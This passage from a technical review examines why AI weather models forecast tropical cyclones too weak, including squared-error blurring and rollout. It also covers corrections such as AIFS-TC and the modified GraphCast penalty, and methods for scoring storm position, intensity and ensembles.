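*3DTCR* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for the first two. It compares maximum winds from three sources with IBTrACS for the same 2,242 cases in the western North Pacific in 2024. One source was FuXi, an AI model, and another was a set of simulations with WRF, a physics-based regional model, on a 3 km grid centred on the recorded storms.

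| Source of the wind | Bias |
|---|---|
| ERA5 | −15.4 m/s (−30 knots) |
| FuXi forecasts | −17.1 m/s (−33 knots) |
| WRF simulations, 3 km grid | −4.8 m/s (−9 knots) |

FuXi's bias against ERA5, the difference between the first two rows, is only about −3 knots, so nearly all of its underestimate of wind speed was already present in ERA5. WRF, with its fine grid, removed about 70% of ERA5's bias, though part of that reduction may come from its different physics.

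ERA5 explains less of the weak bias in other models. In the 2023 test by DeMaria and colleagues, ECMWF's forecasts began with a wind bias of about −20 knots. The AI models' negative bias grew larger than that within 12 hours and kept growing for about three days, so something in the models was also weakening the storms.

Grid resolution also matters less for pressure than for wind. AIFS has grid cells of about 0.25 degrees, and the IFS has cells of about 0.1 degrees. Without rollout, the AIFS-like model still matched or beat the IFS on central pressure, so the coarser grid can't explain why the operational AIFS does worse. Philippé and colleagues did not report maximum winds, which depend more than central pressure on resolving the eyewall.

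The third cause is the squared-error penalty. When a storm's future position is uncertain, a blurred, weak storm has a smaller expected penalty than a sharp one that may be in the wrong place. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, tested this by training GraphCast further with a penalty that measures errors in position and strength separately, so that weakening features whose position is uncertain no longer lowers the penalty.

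They then compared the two versions on tropical cyclones from the summer of 2022. The original GraphCast's storms grew weaker relative to the best tracks as lead time increased. The retrained version's storms stayed about as strong as those in ECMWF's analyses, and its track errors were the same as the original's. In five-day forecasts of Hurricane Ian, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km of its real position, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Storms in ECMWF's analyses are also too weak compared with the best tracks, and the new penalty did not correct that part of the bias.

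Rollout, the fourth cause, makes the squared-error problem worse. A storm's position becomes less certain the further ahead the model predicts, so blurring the storm reduces the squared error more. The AIFS developers found some smoothing after the first, single-step stage of training, and more after rollout. *A comparison of stretched-grid and limited-area modelling for data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2025) reports the same effect in regional models, where rollout significantly reduced the variability of every quantity shown.

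The retrained GraphCast also went through 12 steps of rollout, as many as AIFS, yet its storms stayed strong. Subich and colleagues found that rollout added a little smoothing, but far less than it does under the squared-error penalty. The AIFS-like model, trained with the squared-error penalty but without rollout, also did well. The weakening seems to come mainly from combining the two, so developers can remove much of it by changing either one, though neither change adds the intensity missing from the training data.

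ECMWF has since made some progress in reducing smoothing. In *Implementation of AIFS v2*, Clare, Hahner and colleagues describe the 2026 version's single forecasts as partially less smooth than before, although the standard scores did not directly improve. They give no storm intensities.

### Correcting the forecast afterwards: AIFS-TC

Another approach leaves the weather model alone and corrects its intensity forecasts. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, trained such a correction for AIFS Single on storms from 2016 to 2024. It has two parts. A set of decision trees uses 112 quantities derived from the AIFS forecast and the storm's record up to the start time. A neural network uses some of the same quantities together with the forecast wind, temperature, humidity and pressure-surface heights around the storm. Each part predicts how far off AIFS will be, and the system combines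 the two:

corrected wind = AIFS wind + 0.6 × tree correction + 0.4 × network correction

If AIFS forecasts 50 knots, the trees suggest adding 70 and the network suggests adding 60, the corrected forecast is 50 + 42 + 24 = 116 knots. Separate models correct the central pressure in the same way. During training, cases of rapid intensification counted double. (An AI coding agent, Claude Fable 5, designed and built the system in a few hours from Allen's written instructions.)

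The test used 70 storms from 2025, which the correction had not seen. The comparison included Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which the paper calls FNV3, and the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts where they exist. The figures are averages over lead times from 12 hours to seven days, with the mean absolute error first and the bias in brackets, all in knots:

| Cases | AIFS Single | AIFS-TC | WeatherNext Cyclones | Official forecast |
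|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 28.9 (−28.8) | 10.8 (−1.9) | 10.2 (−4.2) | |
| North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 35.3 (−35.3) | 11.0 (−3.2) | 10.7 (−4.5) | 10.7 (+0.6) |
| Southern hemisphere | 25.0 (−24.9) | 10.7 (−9.7) | 11.4 (−11.0) | |
| Rapid intensification, North Atlantic and eastern Pacific | 71.1 (−71.1) | 20.9 (−19.5) | 23.8 (−23.0) | 20.1 (−19.7) |

The fall in mean absolute error from 28.9 to 10.8 knots is better evidence of improvement than the fall in bias from about −29 to −2 knots. Adding 29 knots to every forecast would also have removed the bias, but it would have turned many tropical depressions into strong tropical storms. The lower absolute error means that the system learned which storms needed a large correction. The remaining bias, −1.9 knots worldwide, varied by region. Corrected storms were still almost 10 knots too weak in the southern hemisphere and slightly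 too strong in the western Pacific.

Central-pressure forecasts improved less because AIFS's original pressure forecasts had less error to correct. The worldwide mean absolute error fell from 11.6 to 7.9 hPa, and the bias fell from +10.2 to +1.5 hPa.

During rapid intensification, the raw AIFS wind error is about 70 knots, which is more than the maximum wind of a minimal hurricane. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, report a corrected error of about 23 knots, while Allen and colleagues report 20.9 knots. The correction therefore removes about two-thirds of the error or more. The 95% confidence interval for the 20.9-knot figure is about 15 to 29 knots, so the test is too small to rank AIFS-TC, WeatherNext Cyclones and the official forecast on these cases. Data for Category 5 winds came from only two storms.

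All three, including the official forecasts, are still about 20 knots too weak during rapid intensification, even though the official forecasts have almost no bias overall. Splitting cases by outcome would produce this kind of bias. Allen and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of predicting when a storm will strengthen. A forecast that strengthens a storm by the right amount but half a day late is far too weak in the meantime.

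Allen and colleagues also repeated the test using real-time estimates of each storm's starting position and strength instead of the finished best track, and the error rose by at most 0.3 knots. But the comparison slightly disadvantages the official forecasters, because they must publish before the latest AI forecasts arrive.

### Rapid intensification as a yes-or-no forecast

The errors in the last row of that table cover only storms that did intensify rapidly. A model that predicted rapid intensification for every storm might score well there, so researchers also need to count false alarms. TCBench does this by asking whether a model predicts a rise of at least 30 knots in a 24-hour period, and whether one happened. It uses two main scores:

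critical success index = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Peirce skill score = hits / (hits + misses) − false alarms / (false alarms + correct negatives)

Rapid intensification occurs in about one 24-hour period in twenty. Suppose a test has 1,000 periods, 50 of them with rapid intensification, and a model has 20 hits, 30 misses, 20 false alarms and 930 correct negatives. Its critical success index is 20/70, or 0.29, and its Peirce score is 0.40 − 0.02 = 0.38. A model that never predicts rapid intensification would be right in 95% of the periods but score zero on both measures.

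This test depends on the change in wind, so a constant bias doesn't affect it. A model whose storms were always 30 knots too weak could still get a perfect score. Gomez and colleagues found that most models, both AI and physics-based, had little or no skill on storms from 2023. These models' storms therefore fail to strengthen quickly enough, and adding a fixed number of knots to the forecast winds can't correct that.

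WeatherNext Cyclones and a version of Pangu-Weather with a trained correction did best. The Pangu-Weather result probably overstates its skill, because its forecasts started from ERA5 and the system that prepared its input skipped dates on which the observed storm dissipated, when it might have raised false alarms.

### A strong number above a weak wind field

The success of AIFS-TC suggests that the AIFS forecast contains useful information about a storm's future strength, even though the storm on its maps is too weak. The surrounding wind, temperature and humidity can show that conditions favour strengthening. But AIFS-TC is also given the storm's initial strength, and some of its accuracy must come from that alone. Gomez and colleagues separated the two sources in their 2025 study of Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, and found that even simple linear corrections drew information from the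 forecasts that the starting conditions did not contain.

AIFS-TC corrects only the maximum wind and the central pressure, and leaves the forecast maps unchanged. For Hurricane Melissa, the corrected wind roughly followed the storm's evolution into a major hurricane but fell short of the peak, while the raw AIFS forecast never rose above tropical-storm strength. Storm surge, wave or damage calculations based on the AIFS wind field would therefore still simulate a tropical storm. The corrected maximum also can't be used to tell how far the dangerous winds extend or which side of the storm has the worst of them. And because separate models correct wind and pressure, the two corrected values may not be physically consistent with each other.

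A correction also depends on the model it was trained on. If developers change that model's training so that its storms are less weak, the old correction will add too much wind until someone retrains the correction.

WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts a storm's maximum wind and how far winds of 34, 50 and 64 knots extend in each quarter of the storm. Alet and colleagues trained it to forecast these distances using best-track records. It also forecasts the distance from the centre to the strongest wind, but the developers left that out of their published scores because IBTrACS has too few observations of it.

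Liu and colleagues rebuild the wind field around the storm. Their system, 3DTCR, was trained on WRF simulations and generates a 3 km version of that area from a FuXi forecast. On the 2024 storms it reduced FuXi's wind bias by 61%, from about −33 to −13 knots. For Typhoon Kong-rey it also produced a weak-wind eye surrounded by an eyewall, and winds that differed from one side of the storm to the other. The team judged this structure mainly against WRF simulations, whose winds are themselves about 9 knots too weak, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the real wind field than the comparison of maximum winds with IBTrACS. 3DTCR does not move the storm, so any track error in the FuXi forecast remains.

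## Separating a misplaced storm from a weak one

A tracker finds the storm's centre first, so errors in position and strength can be measured separately. Many scores instead compare the forecast with the reference at every grid point, so a misplaced storm and a weak one can score similarly. Most AI weather models are also trained on this kind of comparison, which pushes them towards forecasting weak storms.

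### The double penalty

Suppose a real storm lowers the pressure by an amount A over one block of the map, and a forecast puts an identical storm in the next block, so that the two don't overlap. A grid-point score charges the forecast once for the storm it missed and again for the storm it invented. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. With squared errors and A = 40 hPa, the scores are:

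| Forecast | Error where the real storm is | Error in the next block | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-strength storm, one block off | A² | A² | 2A² = 3,200 |
| Half-strength storm, one block off | A² | 0.25A² | 1.25A² = 2,000 |
| No storm | A² | 0 | A² = 1,600 |
| Half-strength storm, right place | 0.25A² | 0 | 0.25A² = 400 |

Of the first three forecasts, a warning service would probably learn most from the one with the full-strength storm. But that forecast has the worst score, and an empty map scores twice as well.

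Real lows have sloping sides, so a small shift adds less error. If the low has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) profile of radius L, a full-strength forecast scores worse than a forecast with no low once it is misplaced by more than about 1.67L. For L = 100 km that distance is 167 km, not much more than the Met Office model's average three-day track error in the south-west Indian Ocean.

### Why squared-error training weakens storms

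During training, a model doesn't know exactly where a storm will be several days ahead. At any one grid point, the real value could be one of many, and for a forecast value f

expected squared error = variance of the real value + (f − mean of the real value)²

The model can't change the variance, so its best forecast is the mean of all the values that could occur. For a storm, that means averaging maps that each show the storm in a different place it might be.

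Take a low of depth D, whose depth at distance r from the centre is

D × exp(−r² / 2L²)

Let the centre's position be uncertain by a standard deviation of σ in each direction. The average over all possible positions is another Gaussian low:

D × L² / (L² + σ²) × exp(−r² / 2(L² + σ²))

The new low is wider, and its peak depth is multiplied by L²/(L² + σ²). With L = σ = 100 km, this factor is one half, so a 40 hPa low becomes a 20 hPa low with a radius of 141 km. Even with no uncertainty about the storm's true depth, the model would get its best training score by forecasting half that depth.

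The loss of depth depends heavily on the size of the storm. These are the best squared-error forecasts for a 40 hPa low:

| Position uncertainty σ | Mean track error | L = 50 km | L = 100 km | L = 300 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 63 km | 20 hPa | 32 hPa | 39 hPa |
| 100 km | 125 km | 8 hPa | 20 hPa | 36 hPa |
| 200 km | 251 km | 2 hPa | 8 hPa | 28 hPa |

The calculation assumes a round Gaussian low of known depth and size in otherwise uniform pressure. It also assumes that position errors are normally distributed, unbiased and equally large in all directions, and that training reaches the lowest possible squared error. Real cyclones are more sharply peaked and real networks only approximate the optimum, so the table illustrates the effect but does not predict how a particular model will behave.

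Position uncertainty helps explain why a model trained only on six-hour steps kept its storms strong in the rollout experiment by Philippé and colleagues. A storm's position is fairly certain over six hours, so blurring removes little of its depth. If the position uncertainty σ is 20 km and the storm's length scale L is 100 km, the loss is only 4%.

Averaging can weaken wind even more than pressure because wind has a direction. If a storm's centre might pass on either side of a town, the wind there could be 60 knots from the north or from the south, and the average of the two is zero.

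### The same effect at every scale

Subich and colleagues derive a more general version that doesn't need a Gaussian low. Scale the real variations to have a standard deviation of 1. If the forecast's variations have amplitude a and correlation ρ with the real ones, then

mean squared error = 1 + a² − 2aρ

This is smallest when a = ρ. A forecast that correlates at 0.5 with the observations therefore scores best when it varies half as much as they do.

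The result applies separately to each size of weather pattern. A shift of 100 km moves a wave 2,000 km long by a twentieth of its length, so its correlation with the original wave is still 0.95. The same shift moves a 400 km wave by a quarter of its length, and the correlation drops to zero. Squared-error training therefore preserves the large patterns that steer storms and removes much of the detail that makes them intense.

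Subich and colleagues observed this in a coarse version of GraphCast. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, the amplitude ratio (forecast amplitude divided by real amplitude) stayed close to the correlation through most of training. The model first smoothed these patterns, then partly sharpened them as it learned to predict them. *Learning to Advect* (2026) reports that the model it introduces, PARADIS, comes close to the squared-error optimum, as do GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast keeps an amplitude ratio of about 1 at all scales. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI models from 30 start dates and found that every design trained on squared error lost small-scale energy.

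An amplitude ratio well below 1 means the forecast is too smooth, while a ratio near 1 with a low correlation means it has realistic detail in the wrong places. But both measures are averages over the whole globe, so neither can show whether a particular cyclone is too weak.

### Comparing storms around their own centres

The most direct way to remove the difference in position is to line up the forecast and reference storms at their centres and compare the fields around them. The simplest comparison is the difference in central pressure. With whole fields, researchers can also compare how quickly the pressure rises away from the centre and how far the strong winds extend.

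Liu and colleagues used this alignment to train 3DTCR, their system for rebuilding the wind field around a forecast storm. In FuXi's forecasts of typhoons Mawar and Doksuri, the storm centre drifted further from its analysed position as lead time grew. Training on a fixed map would have penalised the network for that drift and led it to produce smooth storms. The team therefore matched the structure around FuXi's centre with the structure around the centre in the detailed WRF simulation.

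A storm-centred comparison doesn't measure position error, so it needs a track error beside it. It also leaves out any storm that the tracker can't find. Finally, it can make a track error look like an intensity error. If a forecast wrongly takes a hurricane over land, the forecast storm loses its supply of warm water and weakens, so the comparison shows a storm that is too weak.

### Shifting the forecast until it fits

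Researchers can also slide the forecast across the map until it best matches the reference, then report the shift and the remaining error. *Distortion Representation of Forecast Errors* (Hoffman, 1995) used this method to split forecast error into displacement, amplitude and a residual, with a shift that can vary smoothly across the map.

A related method, contiguous rain area (CRA) verification, works on one rain area at a time. The Australian research centre CAWCR's *CRA (entity-based) verification* gives the formula:

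total error = displacement error + volume error + pattern error

The total mean squared error is the sum of the displacement, volume and pattern errors. The displacement error is how much the shift reduces the total. The volume error is the squared difference between the forecast and reference averages after the shift, and the pattern error is the remainder.

Here is an invented low on a strip of six cells, each 50 km wide. The numbers show how far the pressure is below its surroundings, in hPa:

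| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Forecast | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast moved 100 km | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

The shift reduces the mean squared error from 433 to 100, so displacement accounts for 333. After the shift, the averages are 6.7 and 13.3 hPa. The square of their difference is the volume error, about 44, and the remaining 56 is the pattern error.

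The names of these components can mislead. More than half of the remaining error counts as pattern, even though the forecast low has exactly the right shape and is only half as deep as it should be. The displacement component, measured in squared error, is also smaller when the forecast storm is weaker. A full-strength forecast 100 km off would have a displacement error of 667, twice that of the half-depth forecast, although its centre is no further away. Reporting the shift in kilometres avoids this problem.

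*Toward better understanding of the contiguous rain area (CRA) method* tested the method on radar images of rain that had been moved and amplified by known amounts. The method recovered these changes except when the rain had been moved more than 200 km and the rain area was defined by a high threshold. Splitting the error into components nearly always identified the right source when the split used squared error, but was less reliable when it used correlation.

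*Unraveling positional and structural errors in numerical weather forecast models* (2021) reports that, in real forecasts from physics-based models, misplaced features accounted for more than half of the error variance in every region and at every lead time studied, and structural errors for only about 25%. These percentages don't carry over to AI models, because a model with weaker features would have less displacement error even if it put them in the same wrong places.

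Shifting the whole map at once is a much weaker test. *Pointwise is Pointless?* (2026), a study of very short-range rain forecasts, found that the best single shift improved the score by less than 1%. It concluded that large-scale displacement was not the main remaining error, and after alignment the versions of the model differed mostly in amplitude. However, a single shift can't correct both a storm that is too far east and another that is too far west.

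A difference in displacement is more convincing when several measures agree. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares HRRRCast, a regional AI model, with the physics-based HRRR. It measures displacement by the distance between the overall centres of the thunderstorm areas, the distance between matched pairs of storms, and a shift estimated from the whole radar field. HRRRCast generally had the smaller displacement on all three measures.

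### Comparing regions of strong wind

Another approach marks the region of strong wind, or of low pressure, on each map and compares the two regions. Chalumeau and colleagues use several measures, including these two:

overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one region

Hausdorff distance = the largest distance from any cell in one region to the nearest cell in the other

Overlap is also called intersection over union. It runs from 0 for regions that don't touch to 1 for identical ones.

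Suppose the real region of strong wind is a square 200 km on a side, and the forecast has the same square 100 km too far east. The regions share 20,000 km² and together cover 60,000 km², so the overlap is 0.33. The Hausdorff distance is 100 km.

Each measure has a blind spot:

- Once the squares no longer touch, the overlap is zero whether the forecast is 250 km or 1,000 km off.
- The Hausdorff distance depends on the single worst cell. If the forecast square were in exactly the right place but one extra 50 km cell of strong wind appeared 600 km away, the distance would be 600 km, while the overlap would still be 0.94. (Chalumeau and colleagues also use the G-score, which works with average distances and is therefore less sensitive to one stray cell.)

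How researchers define the region matters at least as much as how they measure the overlap. A fixed threshold, such as 64 knots, marks the area where the forecast puts hurricane-force winds, which is close to what a warning service needs. But if the forecast makes the storm too weak, the region shrinks, so errors in both strength and position affect the overlap. For the 200 km square, an overlap of 0.5 could come from a region of the right size that is 67 km off, or from one in the right place with half the area.

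A percentile threshold marks the region with, say, the strongest 10% of winds on each map. That region stays the same if every forecast wind is 20 knots too low, or half of what it should be. Comparing forecast and observed regions therefore tests placement separately from a uniform weak bias, but it can't detect that bias. Chalumeau and colleagues used this method to show that FGN and GenCast placed strong winds better than ECMWF's ensemble did, even though both models made the peak winds too weak. The method can't distinguish a displaced region from one with the wrong shape, and it marks a "strongest 10%" even on a map without a storm.

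Using both thresholds is more informative than using either alone. If the percentile overlap is high but the fixed-threshold overlap is low, the storm is probably well placed but too weak. If both are low, the storm is probably misplaced or misshapen and may also be weak.

A simpler remedy is to allow for near misses. *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) expands every forecast and observed storm into a window 33 km (11 pixels) wide before counting hits, misses and false alarms. A one-pixel storm forecast 9 km off then gets a critical success index of 0.57, instead of the zero it would get from exact matching. The method hides small offsets by design, but it still counts a storm forecast below the threshold as a miss, even if its position is correct.

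### Fixed boxes and weather stations

When researchers measure a forecast storm's strength by the strongest wind inside a fixed box, a storm that leaves the box looks too weak. Suppose the observed and forecast storms both peak at 90 knots, but the forecast storm passes outside the box and the strongest forecast wind inside is 30 knots. The score then records a 60-knot shortfall. Chalumeau and colleagues measure peak-wind bias in a box that encloses the whole observed track plus a margin of 2.25 degrees (about 250 km). A forecast storm that follows the right path too slowly stays inside this box, but one that strays far to the side may leave it. Position errors could therefore explain some of the weak bias at longer lead times.

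Checking against a weather station is even harder because it samples a single point. Suppose the 40 hPa low with a radius of 100 km passes directly over a station. A forecast with the right depth but a track 100 km to one side gives a pressure drop of only 24 hPa there, and so does a forecast with the right track but a low only 24 hPa deep. The two forecasts need different corrections but look the same at the station. A misplaced storm can also make the forecast wind look too strong, if the real eye passes over the station and the forecast puts the eyewall there.

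Pressure readings from several stations on both sides of the track can help distinguish a misplaced storm from a weak one, including for midlatitude storms such as Storm Amy. If the forecast pressure is too high at all of the stations, the forecast storm is probably too weak. If it is too high on one side and too low on the other, the forecast storm is probably misplaced.

### Changing the training penalty

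Developers can also remove the reward for blurring. Subich and colleagues start by rewriting the squared error for each size of weather pattern:

squared error = (1 − a)² + 2a(1 − ρ)

The first term charges for the wrong amplitude and the second for poor correlation. But the second term also contains a, so a model can reduce the charge for poor correlation by making its patterns weaker. Their modified penalty closes off that option:

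modified error = (1 − a)² + 2 × max(1, a²) × (1 − ρ)

For a correlation of 0.5, the two penalties are:

| Forecast amplitude a | Squared error | Modified error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.24 | 1.48 |

The squared error is lowest at half amplitude, while the modified error is lowest at full amplitude. A model trained on the modified error should therefore forecast one plausible storm at full strength, even when the position is uncertain.

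The retrained GraphCast kept its cyclones strong and made much more detailed five-day forecasts. The original had lost a quarter of the energy in patterns 1,250 km long. The retrained model's energy stayed realistic down to patterns about 160 km long, but its longer-range forecasts had too much energy below that length. Retraining took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train similar models from scratch.

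Added detail could be noise unrelated to the weather. To check, Subich and colleagues grouped forecasts started at different times into makeshift ensembles. The retrained model's probability scores improved, while the error of the ensemble average barely changed, which is good evidence that the new detail was more than noise. But the penalty works on total energy over the globe, and realistic energy doesn't guarantee strong cyclones. FGN, which was trained differently, had more small-scale energy in 2025 than ECMWF's analyses, but its peak winds near cyclones were still too weak.

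In *FastNet*, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025) applied the modified penalty to a model from the Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute with a coarse grid of about 1 degree. Grid-point errors rose by a few percent. Forecasts of Hurricane Ian had a clearer structure and stronger winds, but the central pressure was still too high even compared with ERA5, probably because of the coarse grid. For strong-wind cases across 2022, the original version more often predicted pressure that was too low with winds that were too weak, which is physically inconsistent. The retrained version tended to predict pressure that was too high with winds that were too weak. Retraining therefore improved the winds and their consistency with the pressure more than it improved central pressure itself.

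The team also tried a separate penalty on wind speed. The usual penalty applies to the two wind components, so when the wind's direction is uncertain, a model can reduce its error by forecasting a lower speed. Adding the speed penalty reduced this bias toward weak winds, though forecasts of the very strongest winds were still too low.

Canada's weather service has tested how sharpening an AI model's forecasts affects their accuracy at longer lead times. Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling*, trained two versions of their AI model GEML, one with squared error and one further trained with the modified penalty. The sharper version matched the other's correlation with the analyses at all scales until about day 5, when it began to fall behind on large-scale patterns. The team then used each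 version to guide a physics-based model and checked the results against weather balloons. Guidance from the sharper version produced better forecasts at short range, but errors were up to 10% larger beyond day 3 in winter and day 6 in summer. As of April 2026, the team planned to use the squared-error version for medium-range forecasts and was still experimenting with the sharper one for forecasts up to 84 hours. The team reported no results for cyclone strength.

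## Scoring ensemble forecasts of storms

When a storm's position is uncertain, a model that produces a single forecast can lower its squared error by blurring the storm. An ensemble avoids this problem because each member can contain a full-strength storm in a different place. Ensembles are harder to score, though, because there may be 50 forecast positions to compare with one actual position.

### Why the average track can mislead

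The simplest method is to average the members' positions and measure the distance from that average to the real storm. Kossaifi and colleagues compared ATLAS with GenCast this way and found ATLAS had the smaller error beyond 80 hours.

The average of the members' positions can lie where no member puts the storm. Suppose 25 of 50 members turn a typhoon north-east and the other 25 keep it moving west, so that after five days the two groups are 800 km apart. The average position is midway between them, 400 km from every member. If the real typhoon turns north-east, half the members are right but the average is 400 km off. An ensemble with all 50 members at the midpoint would have the same error in its average position, even though none of its members forecast either outcome.

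Chalumeau and colleagues show that, for Typhoon Bualoi in 2025, the members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble split into separate clusters at intermediate lead times. An average track can't represent these clusters, so researchers also use scores that compare the whole set of members with what happened.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far a forecast distribution lies from the observed value. For an ensemble it is

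CRPS = average distance from a member to the observation − ½ × average distance between two members

A lower CRPS is better. The first term is the members' mean absolute error. The second lowers the score when the members are spread out, so an ensemble isn't penalized for spread that reflects real uncertainty. For a single forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error.

Here are three invented four-member forecasts of central pressure, for a storm whose real value was 950 hPa:

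| Ensemble | Members (hPa) | Error of the average | Average distance to observation | Half the average distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 953, 954, 956, 957 | 5 hPa | 5.0 | 1.2 | 3.8 hPa |
| Moderate | 940, 950, 960, 970 | 5 hPa | 10.0 | 8.3 | 1.7 hPa |
| Wide | 915, 935, 975, 995 | 5 hPa | 30.0 | 23.3 | 6.7 hPa |

All three ensembles have an average central pressure of 955 hPa, so the error of the average can't distinguish them. The moderate ensemble has the best continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The narrow ensemble understates the uncertainty, and the wide one is spread too widely to be much use.

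These figures use the "fair" version of the score, which averages the second term over pairs of different members. The ordinary version also pairs each member with itself, which worsens the scores of small ensembles. The fair version removes this effect, but large ensembles still have practical advantages. If an outcome has a 1% chance, about 60% of 50-member ensembles will contain no example, while a 1,000-member ensemble will almost certainly contain at least one. Alet and colleagues report that WeatherNext Cyclones captures rare events better with 1,000 members than with 50.

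To compute the CRPS for tracks, researchers replace pressure differences with great-circle distances. If the storm follows either group of members in the two-group typhoon forecast, that forecast has a CRPS of about 200 km. The ensemble bunched midway between the groups has a CRPS of 400 km, so the CRPS distinguishes two forecasts that have the same average track.

### The probability at the real position

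Another approach turns the members into a map of probability and reads off its value where the storm really was. Chalumeau and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Place a bell-shaped bump of probability on each member's forecast position.
2. Average the bumps to get a probability per square kilometre.
3. Take the negative logarithm of that probability at the observed position. This is the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, and lower is better.

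The bumps need to be wide enough to fill the gaps between members but narrow enough to show separate clusters. The team chose the width for each storm, model and lead time by leaving out a fifth of the members at a time and checking how well the rest predicted them. They set a minimum of 13.9 km, half a grid cell, because the tracker reports positions only at grid points.

The NLL penalizes a confident miss much more heavily than the CRPS does. When the ensemble members agree closely, the CRPS grows in proportion to their distance from the real storm, but the NLL grows with the square of that distance. One badly missed storm can therefore have a large effect on a model's average NLL.

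### Whether the spread matches the error

Calibration means that the forecast probabilities match how often things happen. In a well-calibrated ensemble the real storm behaves like one more member, so, as *A Synergistic Approach* (2026) puts it in its definitions, the spread should equal the error of the ensemble mean. Hu and colleagues give the usual ratio for weather fields, which for positions becomes

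spread–error ratio = √((N + 1)/N) × spread / error of the mean

N is the number of members. Spread is the root-mean-square distance of the members from their average, and the error is a root-mean-square over many forecasts. The square root corrects for the ensemble's size and adds only 1% for 50 members. A ratio below 1 means the members are too close together, a fault called underdispersion.

Ensemble spread and track error have to be averaged in the same way before they are compared. If position errors follow a bell curve, their mean is about 11% smaller than their root-mean-square value. Dividing a root-mean-square spread by a mean track error would therefore give a perfect ensemble a ratio of 1.13 instead of 1, which is enough to hide mild underdispersion.

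Physics-based ensembles tend to be underdispersed at long lead times. *Improving Tropical Cyclone Forecasts through Objective Ensemble Track-Error Reduction* (2026) compares the ensembles of ECMWF, the Met Office and the US weather service (GEFS). After six days, their mean positions were off by 733, 768 and 684 km respectively. Spread generally grew more slowly than error at long lead times, though ECMWF's spread stayed fairly close to its error through much of the short and medium range.

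The evidence on AI ensembles is mixed. *Anomalous Diffusion of Tropical Cyclones Observed in Huge Ensembles of Hindcasts* (2026) reports a ratio near 0.9 out to seven days for an AI ensemble of 7,424 members, with a confidence interval that included 1 at most lead times. The test covered only one summer, because the forecasts take up three petabytes. For two cyclones near India, *MAUSAM* (2025) found that GenCast's spread hardly changed with lead time, while that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble grew quickly. GenCast's seven-day forecasts placed both storms away from the Indian coast, but its four-day forecasts were much better than ECMWF's. Two storms are too few to show whether GenCast is generally overconfident.

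More spread doesn't necessarily make a better forecast. Hu and colleagues produce the 48 members of Pangu-Bayes by combining eight versions of the network with six disturbed versions of the atmosphere. In one set of forecasts, disturbing only the atmosphere gave a narrower range of storm positions than varying only the network, but its track errors were 29% smaller. The team chose those forecasts partly because they showed this advantage, so 29% is not typical.

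A rank histogram tests calibration in more detail. For each case, researchers sort the members from lowest to highest and count how many fall below the observed value. With 49 members there are 50 possible places for the observation, and in a calibrated ensemble each should come up 2% of the time. The shape of the histogram helps diagnose the fault:

- A U shape means the observation falls outside the whole ensemble too often, so there is too little spread.
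- A dome means it falls near the middle too often, so there is too much spread.
- A pile-up at the top end alone means the forecasts are too low, which for wind means too weak.

A flat histogram is necessary for good calibration but doesn't show that the forecasts are useful. An ensemble of randomly chosen past years could produce one without predicting anything about the present storm.

### Four ensembles on 178 cyclones

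Chalumeau and colleagues used most of these tools to compare three AI ensembles, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They selected 178 cyclones from around the world with peak winds of at least 64 knots, and ran or collected one 15-day forecast per storm from each model in two settings.

The first setting covers 125 storms from 2021–2023, with 50 members per model. It includes GenCast and FourCastNet 3, which were trained only on ERA5, and ERA5 is also the reference for wind and pressure fields. The second covers 53 storms from 2025, with 49 members per model because some archived files were missing. It uses FGN and an operational version of GenCast, both of which Google had trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses, and those analyses are also the reference for the fields. Reference storm positions in both settings come from IBTrACS.

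The detection rate in this table is the average share of ensemble members in which the tracker found the right storm. The NLL covers only storms that appeared in enough members of every model, which left 106 from 2021–2023 and 41 from 2025.

| Setting | Model | Detection rate | Mean NLL | Storms on which it had the best NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2023 | GenCast | 74.9% | 13.31 | 48% |
| 2021–2023 | FourCastNet 3 | 73.5% | 13.39 | 29% |
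| 2021–2023 | ECMWF ensemble | 72.4% | 13.49 | 23% |
| 2025 | FGN | 78.9% | 12.13 | 59% |
| 2025 | GenCast, operational | 78.0% | 12.55 | 34% |
| 2025 | ECMWF ensemble | 66.2% | 13.06 | 7% |

Because the NLL is a logarithm, the 2025 gap of 0.93 between FGN and ECMWF's ensemble means that FGN typically put about 2.5 times as much probability at the storm's real position. FGN's average score is equivalent to spreading the probability evenly over a circle that contains the storm and has a radius of about 240 km. For ECMWF's ensemble, the radius is about 390 km. In 2021–2023, GenCast had a much smaller advantage, putting about 20% more probability at the real position than ECMWF's ensemble did.

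FGN beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms, which chance can't plausibly explain. The operational GenCast beat that ensemble on 78%. FGN's lead over GenCast is less certain, because it won on 61% of the storms, a margin that two equally good models would produce about one time in ten.

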